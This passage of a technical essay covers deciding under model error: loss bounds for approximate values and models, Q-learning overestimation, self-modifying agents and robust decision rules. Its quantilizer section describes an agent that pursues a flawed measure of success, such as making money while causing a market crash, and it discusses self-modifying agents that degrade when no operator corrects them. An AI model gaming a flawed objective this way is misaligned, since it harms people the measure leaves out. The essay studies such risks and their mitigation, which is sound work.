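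Maximizing expected utility sometimes means taking gambles that usually fail. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He defends the gamble by imagining 1,000 people drowning. The safe option saves one of them at random, which gives each person a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble raises that chance to 1%, so every one of them would want the rescuer to take it.

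Carlsmith's second argument imagines drawing one ball at random from an urn of 100, where ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the 1,000, doesn't care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, because the two are equally likely. Moving people from ball to ball eventually leaves ten on each, so the gamble is as good as saving ten people for certain. The argument counts each life equally, regardless of who else survives. Someone who especially wants to avoid saving nobody would reject the claim that moving Bob to ball 2 makes no difference, because two balls would then save someone instead of one.

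A rescuer who takes this gamble 50 times has a 61% chance of saving nobody, while a colleague who always takes the safe option saves 50 people. The gamble would still match the safe option on average if its true chance of success were only 0.1%. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on that chance down to 0.1%, so 50 failures are very weak evidence against the policy.

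The failures are just as little evidence for the estimate, because a rescuer who had invented the 1% figure, and whose plan could never work, would have the same record. Carlsmith's examples avoid this problem by using coins and urns with known chances. In other cases, the agent can test its predictions about more common events, as Ord and colleagues recommend for rare disasters. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of success because it must pass three stages, with chances of 20%, 25% and 20%. Out of 50 such projects, about ten should pass the first stage. If none does, the agent has strong evidence that its estimates are too high, because the chance of this would be about 1 in 70,000 if they were correct.

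## How much value can an approximate model or calculation cost?

A misspecified model or a rough calculation causes errors in an agent's estimates. If the agent knows how large these errors could be, it can work out the most it could lose by acting as if its estimates were correct (the plug-in rule). This maximum loss is low for one decision, but over a long sequence of decisions it can be most of what the agent could have gained.

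### One decision

Suppose every estimate is within e of the option's true expected utility. The agent may overestimate the option it chooses by up to e and underestimate the best one by up to e, so the chosen option's true expected utility is at most 2e below the best option's.

If each estimate is within e of the true value, choosing the option with the highest estimate can lose up to 2e. Suppose a marquee is worth 70 points and a hall 60, and a planner estimates both at 65. Each estimate is off by only 5 points, but if she breaks the tie by choosing the hall, she loses 10.

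If each estimate is off by at most e and the top estimate leads the runner-up by k points, the agent can lose at most 2e − k by choosing the top option. If the lead is more than 2e, the top option is certainly the best, and the agent has no reason to refine its estimates before choosing.

A model with a small average error can still lead to a poor choice. The straight-line model of a treatment's benefit had a typical error of only about 6 points, but using it led to a dose that was worth nothing when the best dose was worth 100.

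### Many decisions

In a sequence of decisions, each choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next one. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

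A reward t steps away counts gᵗ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 100 if g is 0.99. 1/(1 − g) is called the effective horizon, because rewards much further away than that many steps count for little.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. An agent that knew these values would only have to look one step ahead, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and g times the average value of the next state. Most problems have too many states for an exact calculation, so the agent uses approximate values. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), prove that if every approximate value is within e of the true one, the agent loses at most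 2ge/(1 − g):

1. Take the state from which the agent loses the most in total, and call that loss L.
2. Only the value of the next state is uncertain, and it is multiplied by g, so the estimate for each action is within ge of the truth. By the bound for one decision, the chosen action would be at most 2ge worse than the best if the agent acted perfectly afterwards.
3. The agent doesn't act perfectly afterwards. From the next state on it may lose up to L more, which counts as gL now.
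4. So L ≤ 2ge + gL, and therefore L ≤ 2ge/(1 − g).

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98, out of a total reward of at most 100. A single mistake reduces the reward by at most 0.0198, but the agent may repeat it at every step.

A driver could lose exactly this much. Suppose he ends each day at one of two depots, earning 0.5 if he goes to the north depot and 0.5198 if he goes to the south. He has the same choice the next day wherever he is, so both depots have the same true value. If he overestimates the north depot's value by 0.01 and underestimates the south's by 0.01, the two choices look equally good to him. If he then always goes north, he loses 0.0198 a day, or 1.98 in total.

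*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the bound as limiting the loss from a 1% error to 198%. If e is 1% of the largest possible total, which is 100, then e is 1 and the bound is 198. The agent can't lose more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss in this case.

The agent can't measure e directly because it doesn't know the true values. Singh and Yee describe a test in which the agent recalculates the value of every state once, using its current values for the states that can follow. If no value changes by more than d, then e is at most d/(1 − g). With g = 0.99, the agent can be sure that the error is at most 0.01 only if no value changes by more than 0.0001. This test detects approximation error, but it can't detect a misspecified model, because the recalculation uses the same model.

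### Errors in the model

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, deals with errors in the model. Suppose each reward in the model is within r of the true one, and the model puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. The lemma says that a policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most

r/(1 − g) + gp/(1 − g)²

The first term is the sum of a reward error of r at every step over the effective horizon. A wrong transition can also happen at any of those steps, but the agent may then lose all the reward it would have received from that point on, which can be as much as 1/(1 − g). The loss from transition errors can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. With g = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the rewards changes a policy's value by at most 0.1, while an error of 0.001 in the transitions can change it by up to 9.9.

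Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this formula exaggerates large errors. It counts a share p of the probability as newly misplaced at every step, even after the model and reality have already diverged, so the total can exceed 100%. They prove that the exact limit is

1/(1 − g) − (1 − r)/(1 − g(1 − p))

The table gives both limits when the rewards are right and p is 0.001.

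| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Original limit | Exact limit | Exact limit as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |

An error can reach the exact limit. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and has a 0.1% chance each night of breaking down for good, but the model leaves out breakdowns. With g = 0.99, the model gives the machine a value of 100, but the true value is 91. With g = 0.999, the model gives a value of 1,000, but the true value is about 500.

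So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that chooses the policy that looks best in the model can lose up to twice the exact limit, for the same reason as in a single decision. With g = 0.99 and p = 0.001, that is 18 points. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) had already derived the same limit for transition errors in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, and they give a case close to it. In terms of machines, one never breaks down and another has a 0.2% chance of breaking down each night, but in the model both have a 0.1% chance. The agent may then pick the worse machine and get 83.5 instead of 100.

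The model's largest error may be irrelevant to a particular policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average transition error over the states the policy would visit in the model. An agent can therefore estimate its policy's value accurately while being badly wrong about a state it never reaches, such as the new hall for the planner who never books it.

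Even on the states an agent does visit, a model that predicts single steps well may be poor for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of an AI system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took as input, so their one-step accuracy may not explain the result.

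### Looking less far ahead

Model errors do more harm over longer horizons, so an agent with a poor model can sometimes do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning over a horizon shorter than the true one can produce a better policy. The shorter horizon leaves out some real rewards, but also the predictions most likely to be wrong. *POMRL* (2022) explains that the best horizon gets longer as the agent gathers more data.

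Suppose an agent is choosing among fifteen plans. It knows exactly how much reward each plan will give this year, and these rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across plans. The plans' later rewards vary independently, also with a standard deviation of 1, but the agent's predictions of them have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted total, it gets about 0.67 more than the average plan gives. If it ignores the later rewards, it gets 1.74 more. Including the later rewards would be better only if the prediction errors had a standard deviation below about 1.4.

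A short horizon is therefore a crude kind of shrinkage that treats all distant rewards as equal to their average. In this example, shrinking the predictions by the right amount would raise the gain only from 1.74 to 1.77.

*HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a planner on four simulated control tasks without changing its learned model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6. Some of this loss may come from the search rather than the model, because the planner tried a fixed number of action sequences and longer sequences are harder to search.

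Shortening the horizon can also hide information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent that learns only from fixed-length segments may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, if two roads look identical for ten miles but only one leads to the town, an agent that judges roads by the next five miles will never learn which to take.

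### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, doesn't require a model. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, for each action in each state. After it takes an action and reaches a new state, it moves the estimate for that action towards

reward + g × (highest Q in the new state)

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which is called the optimizer's curse. In Q-learning, the agent uses that overestimate to update its estimate for the previous state, so the error carries back to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds c at every step and the discount factor is g, the estimates end up too high by gc/(1 − g), which is 99c when g is 0.99.

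Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents tend to overestimate the value of their best action when they approximate Q with neural networks or similar methods. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −w and w, the highest estimate is too high by w(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For an agent with five actions, 60 steps from its goal, they calculated that learning was likely to fail unless w was below about 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. In one version of their robot simulation, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

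*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random rewards could have the same effect even when the agent stored every estimate exactly. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar roulette bets, which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, standard Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at more than $22. It overestimated all the bets by almost the same amount but did not overestimate walking away, so an agent following these estimates would have kept betting.

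His remedy was a form of sample splitting. The agent learns two sets of estimates from separate experience and uses the first to pick the action that looks best and the second to value it. The result can underestimate the best action's value, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) later proved, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, that estimation errors from any source can lead to overestimation. If m actions are equally good and their estimates average out to the true value with a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions with a typical error of 3 points, that is at least 1 point. They also found large overestimates in DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games with a neural network. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation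 began. Their version, Double DQN, used an older copy of the same network as the second set of estimates, which made the values more accurate and raised scores in several games.

But an older copy shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates within one network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. This version scored 31% higher than Double DQN on a standard summary of the scores. Using two separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved the summary score by only 23%. So the version with the most accurate values did not necessarily choose best.

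Methods that don't target overestimation can also reduce it. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) found that layer normalisation, a common technique for keeping the signals inside a network on a similar scale, reduced overestimation more than methods designed to do so. Agents can also add up several observed rewards before relying on an estimate, so that errors pass through fewer updates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports large accumulated errors when agents update from one step at a time, and suggests that this accumulation may be a basic obstacle to using Q-learning on long tasks.

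### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In the model that Tětek and colleagues study, an agent that can change its own program chooses both an action and its next policy at every step. Everitt and others had shown that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to change its program. Tětek and colleagues compared four kinds of error that make an agent slightly imperfect. The table gives the limits for each kind when the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the largest possible total is 100.

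| Error | Size in this example | Most the agent can lose from a later step onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | 0.01 per step | 2 |
| Wrong model | 0.001 of the probability at each step | 18 |
| Discounting too steeply | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 |
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 in total, judged at the start | 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, everything after about 917 |

The first three limits don't grow with time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function or model still chooses perfectly by its own standards. It would judge a worse successor to be worse, so it has no reason to become one. The loss can still be large. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven steps with a reward of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers the first option and loses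 86 points as measured by the correct discount factor.

The fourth limit grows exponentially with the delay before a loss begins. Suppose an agent's choices at the start are within e of the best possible, counting all future rewards discounted by a factor g per step. A loss of δ that begins t steps later counts as only gᵗδ at the start, so δ can be as large as e/gᵗ. For example, if g is 0.99 and the maximum reward is 1 per step, the agent could earn 1 at each of the first 917 steps and then switch permanently to a policy that earns nothing. Measured from the start, that plan is less than 0.01 below the best possible. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and whose policy was within 0.01 of the best in every situation, would never lose more than 0.01 from any point onwards.

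Whether this deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If distant rewards really are worth that little, the agent has lost only 0.01. But if its designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor to make the calculation manageable, the deterioration is as bad as it looks.

The results also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, that these changes have no direct effect on the world or the agent's utility, and that no human operator corrects it. Tětek and colleagues stress that their limits describe how badly such an agent could do, and that not every such agent would do so badly.

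### What worst-case bounds leave out

Worst-case bounds give the loss when every error is as large and as harmful as possible. Suppose an agent compares two options, and the errors in its estimates are independent and equally likely to take any value between −e and e. Its average loss is at most about 0.15e, however far apart the options are in value, compared with a worst case of 2e.

Random errors can still cause a total loss that grows in proportion to the effective horizon. In a case from Tětek and colleagues, two actions differ in reward by 2e, and the agent's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be e too high or e too low. The actions then look equally good a quarter of the time. If the agent takes the worse one each time, it loses an average of e/2 per step, a quarter of the worst-case loss.

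Comparing two bounds can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives a tighter bound for underestimates than for overestimates, but notes that the underestimates in a particular run may not be smaller.

An agent can fail completely even when the bound on its lost value is small. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only reward is for reaching a goal. If the reward is 1 and the goal is 500 steps away, then with g = 0.99 the reward is worth only 0.0066 at the start. A policy that never reaches the goal is therefore within 0.0066 of the best possible value.

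The bounds also depend on the size of the error, which a real agent has to infer from limited data. Suppose the machine from the earlier example has run for 1,000 nights without breaking down. By the rule of three, its chance of breaking down could still be as high as about 0.3% a night. With g = 0.99, a model that leaves out breakdowns could therefore overestimate the machine's value by 23 points out of 100, even though it has predicted every night correctly.

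## Which decision rules hold up when the model is wrong?

The plug-in rule, which picks the option with the highest estimate, falls short of the best option by at most twice the largest error in any estimate. That limit is little help to an agent that doesn't know how large its errors could be. Other rules allow for error, but they usually give up some utility if the model is right.

### Choosing for the worst model

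Maxmin expected utility replaces the single model with a set of models. The agent works out each option's expected utility under every model in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose the concert planner thinks it rains on at least 20% of evenings but isn't sure how much higher the rate could be. Her choice depends on the highest rate she allows for.

| Highest rain rate allowed for | Open air, worst case | Marquee, worst case | Hall, worst case | Choice | Loss if the rate is really 20% |
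|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (plug-in rule) | 80 | 74 | 55 | Open air | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 68 | 55 | Marquee | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 53 | 55 | Hall | 25 |

If the true rate is in her set, her choice is worth at least its worst-case figure, so she can use that figure as her estimate without overestimating on average. The rule changes her choice only because rain affects the three options differently. If rain took the same number of points off each, she would choose as before.

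Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Under the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same chances, whatever C is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when C is a sure outcome. They also assume that if an agent finds two options equally good, it finds a coin toss between them at least as good as either.

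Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might be hopeless, but someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back has an even chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. An agent that values this kind of hedge, and meets the other axioms, acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. The theorem gives no method for choosing the set.

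*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same theory, separates the choices an agent can defend to others from those it simply has to make. The paper calls it objectively rational to prefer one option to another if it is at least as good under every model in the set. If the planner allows for rates from 20% to 40%, it is objectively rational to prefer the marquee to the hall. Whether the marquee is better than the open air depends on the model, so she needs another rule to choose between them, and maxmin is a cautious one.

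### Taking the set from the data

In distributionally robust optimisation, the agent considers every distribution within a set distance of the one it estimated from data. It then chooses the decision whose lowest expected utility across those distributions is highest.

Suppose the planner has seen 4 wet evenings out of 20, and her neighbourhood includes every rain rate that a standard 95% test would not reject. The highest such rate is about 41%, so she books the marquee. With 40 wet evenings out of 200, the highest would be about 26%, and she would book the open air. As she gathers more data, the neighbourhood shrinks and her choices approach those of the plug-in rule.

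A shrinking neighbourhood protects her from noise but not from a record that no longer applies. If her 200 evenings came from an unusually dry decade, she would be confident in the wrong rate. To guard against this, she would have to keep the neighbourhood wide however much data she had, and she can't work out how wide from the record alone.

### Penalising unlikely models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule that considers every model but gives less influence to those further from the agent's own. An option's score is the lowest value, over all models p, of

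expected utility under p + t × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the agent's model)

The number t sets how much the agent trusts its model. If t is large, a model has to stay close to the agent's own to lower the score. The most damaging model multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/t), where u is the outcome's utility, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting that model into the formula gives

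score = −t × ln E[exp(−u/t)]

where E is the average under the agent's own model. The agent therefore never has to search through the other models.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payment of 0.8 and a bet. According to the agent's model, the bet has a 90% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The sure payment scores 0.8 whatever t is.

| t | Chance of winning in the most damaging model | Penalty | Score of the bet | Choice |
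|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plug-in rule) | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | Bet |
| 1 | 77% | 0.07 | 0.84 | Bet |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.75 | Sure 0.8 |

The choice flips when t is about 0.66. If the model is right, an agent with t = 0.5 gives up 0.1 by refusing the bet. In return, it knows that an option's true expected utility is at least the option's score minus t times the divergence of the truth from the model. This guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse, whereas a maxmin guarantee fails once the truth is outside the set.

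The rule also makes the agent more cautious as the stakes rise, if t stays the same. With t = 1 and both payoffs doubled, the bet scores 1.51 and the sure payment 1.6, so the agent refuses a bet it would have taken at the original stakes. An agent that trusted its model completely but disliked risk could make the same choices, so an observer may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent distrusts its model or dislikes risk.

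### When every model in the set may be wrong

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) uses axioms to derive a rule for an agent who has several models and suspects that none of them is right. It distinguishes "structured" models, which someone built for a reason, from "unstructured" ones, arbitrary distributions that represent ways the structured models could be wrong. With Hansen and Sargent's penalty, the agent calculates an option's score under each structured model and keeps the lowest.

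Suppose one model gives the bet a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 85%. Maxmin over the two models values the bet at 0.85, so the agent accepts it over the sure 0.8. With a penalty of t = 1, the two models' scores are 0.84 and 0.77. The agent uses the lower score, 0.77, and takes the sure 0.8 instead. In the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors, maxmin is the special case in which the agent allows for uncertainty about which model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

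Their axioms use two rankings. The first includes only preferences that every structured model supports after allowing for that model's possible errors, and it may leave some options unranked. The second determines what the agent does, so it has to rank every option. A "caution" axiom connects the two by requiring the agent to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the first ranking places the uncertain option higher. This is why the agent keeps the lowest score. Without that axiom, the agent could average the two scores, get 0.81 and accept the bet. The weights in such an average can't be the probabilities that each model is true, since the agent thinks the models may all be false. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that the model is the best approximation available.

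They also show why the rule is sensitive to stakes. If the agent's choice between an uncertain option and a sure one never changed when both were mixed, in any proportion, with the same sure outcome, its rule would have to be maxmin.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed, asks how wrong an estimate can be before an option fails to meet a stated requirement. In a simple version, each option has an estimate and an error scale, and

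robustness = (estimate − required value) / error scale

The agent chooses the option with the highest robustness. In the earlier shrinkage example, the speculative option had an estimate of 5 and a noise of 2, and the well-studied option an estimate of 2 and a noise of 0.5. Using the noise as the error scale gives these results:

| Required value | Robustness of speculative option | Robustness of well-studied option | Choice |
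|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4 | Well-studied |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | Speculative |

The speculative option is worth at least 1.5 as long as its estimate is no more than 1.75 error scales too high. An option has zero robustness if the agent requires it to be worth its full estimate. When the estimates are right, how much the agent loses by following the rule depends on its requirement. An agent that requires only 0 picks the well-studied option and gives up 3 points.

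Ben-Haim offers the theory as an alternative to shrinkage for agents that can't supply a prior. He also proves that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to meet the requirement. These conditions hold, for example, when each true value is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation proportional to the error scale.

Critics object that info-gap analysis considers only a range of values around the estimate, which may itself be far from the true value. In the shrinkage example, true values varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate of 5 was almost certainly far too high. Given that prior, the speculative option has a 29% chance of being worth at least 1.5, and the well-studied one has a 59% chance. Info-gap analysis still ranks the speculative option higher. Widening the range doesn't help, because it is still centred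 on 5.

An agent that knew the prior could use it. If it doesn't know the prior, it can still use a robustness analysis to find how much error each option can tolerate, but it has no grounds for treating the most robust option as the most likely to succeed.

### Quantilizers

A model can also go wrong by leaving out something the agent's designers care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which it does without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's proposal for such cases. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what human traders do. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to how common they are in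 that distribution.

No action can then be more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so if trusted actions do k unmeasured harm on average, the quantilizer's actions do at most k/f on average. Suppose one trader in 10,000 uses a strategy that earns 100 but does 1,000 in unmeasured harm, and all other strategies are harmless.

| Agent | Average measured gain | Average harm | Net |
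|---|---|---|---|
| Copies traders at random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Samples from the top tenth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Samples from the top hundredth | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Maximises measured gain | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

If the strategy did no harm, the agent that samples from the top tenth would give up 97 of the 100 it could have earned. The designers must choose f without knowing how much harm the trusted actions do.

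*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee when unmeasured effects can do only a limited amount of good, however much harm they can do. Without that limit, the guarantee disappears. Traders' average results might then depend on rare, hugely beneficial actions that a quantilizer discards because they score badly on measured gain.

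Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with a flawed measure of success. In all three, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the flawed measure. They did much better than agents that imitated the demonstrations in one task, but only when sampling from the top hundredth. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers tested didn't exactly match those in the theory, because they had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to copy it imperfectly.

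An agent that quantilizes separately at each step can lose most of this protection. If it samples from the top half at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### When the plug-in rule is the cautious choice

An agent that has checked the calibration of its forecasts may not need a separate allowance for error. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that knows nothing about its forecasts' accuracy except which calibration tests they pass. The agent looks for the decision rule with the best worst case across all patterns of outcomes consistent with those tests. If the forecasts pass no tests, it should ignore them and prepare for the worst outcome. But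 if they are decision-calibrated, meaning right on average across the cases that lead to each action, the best rule is the plug-in rule, which treats the forecasts as correct and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The reasoning has two steps:

1. Under decision calibration, the plug-in rule's average utility equals its average estimate, whichever of the consistent patterns is true.
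2. One consistent pattern is that every forecast is exactly right. No rule can then beat the plug-in rule, so no rule can guarantee more than that average.

The earlier umbrella example shows how this can be true even when the agent misses an improvement. The agent was right 70% of the time, and would have been right 80% of the time if it had left the umbrella at home on days with a 60% forecast. But if the forecasts had been exactly right, that change would have made it right only 60% of the time. An agent that knows only the averages can't tell these two situations apart, and the plug-in rule makes it right 70% of the time in both.

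Forecasts that pass only weaker tests need different rules. If the forecasts are right only on average within each of several bins, the agent should act on the bin's average and ignore differences within it. Kiyani and colleagues also derive a rule for forecasts that pass another test, which many ordinary regression models roughly pass because of how they are trained. They tried this rule on bicycle rental and house price data.

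| Average utility | Plug-in rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, normal conditions | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, plug-in rule's worst case | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses, normal conditions | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, plug-in rule's worst case | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The theorem assumes that the forecasts pass the tests exactly and continue to do so. If a change in the population makes them fail, the plug-in rule loses its guarantee.

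### How to fit a model that is slightly wrong

An agent that uses the plug-in rule still has to decide how to fit its model to the data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with a third procedure that uses no model. The best of the three in large samples depends on the size of the misspecification error relative to the noise in the data.

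| Procedure | Misspecification much smaller than noise | About equal | Much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the model as closely as possible to the data, then optimise | Best | Least noise, most bias | Worst |
| Fit the model so that its recommended decision would have done best on past data | Middle | Middle on both | Middle |
| Use no model, and take the decision that would have done best on past data | Worst | Most noise, no bias | Best |

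When the two kinds of error are about equal, any of the three procedures can perform best. In a simulation of a seller deciding how much stock to order, the middle procedure had the lowest regret in that case.

The same flaw in a model can matter little in a small sample and a lot in a large one. The planner puts out chairs for five types of concert, and attendance within each type has a standard deviation of 10 people. With 20 past concerts, a model that leaves out concert type predicts better than five separate averages if the standard deviation of the types' true averages is below about 4.5 people. With 200 concerts, that limit falls to about 1.4.

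A small misspecification does almost no harm if it has nearly the same effect as changing one of the model's parameters, because fitting the model then compensates for it. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a normal model with an adjustable mean can still handle a distribution well even though that distribution is never normal.

### Is the caution worth its price?

Critics say robust rules are too cautious. In the bicycle test, the robust rule did 0.011 worse than the plug-in rule in normal conditions and 0.019 better in the plug-in rule's worst case. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would be worth using only if the worst case occurred more than 37% of the time. For the house prices, the threshold is 45%.

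Caution can also prevent learning. In the earlier concert hall example, a ten-concert trial of the new hall would gain the planner 120 points on average. Under maxmin she would refuse the trial because it loses 100 points in the worst case, so she would never find out whether the new hall was better.

The other complaint is that the set of models, the penalty t and the measure of distance between models are all arbitrary. If Hansen and Sargent's rule measured distance by squared differences in probability instead of logarithms, the bet's score at t = 0.5 would rise from 0.75 to 0.81, and the agent would accept the bet. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) concede in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that the analysis may yield little of value if the set of possible errors is too large.

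Defenders reply that the plug-in rule also relies on a set, one that contains a single model, and that this is the strongest assumption of all. They can add that the exact choice of set often doesn't change the decision. For example, the concert planner chooses the marquee whether the highest rain rate she allows for is 30% or 80%.

A critic can agree that the planner should consider more than one model and still prefer averaging over the models to planning for the worst case. If the planner is right to give the 20% rain rate a probability of 0.8 and the 40% rate a probability of 0.2, choosing the marquee under maxmin leaves her worse off by an average of 3.2 points per concert. The marquee is better on average only if the 40% rate has a probability above about 0.43. Whether she should use maxmin therefore depends on whether she can judge if that probability is above or below 0.43.
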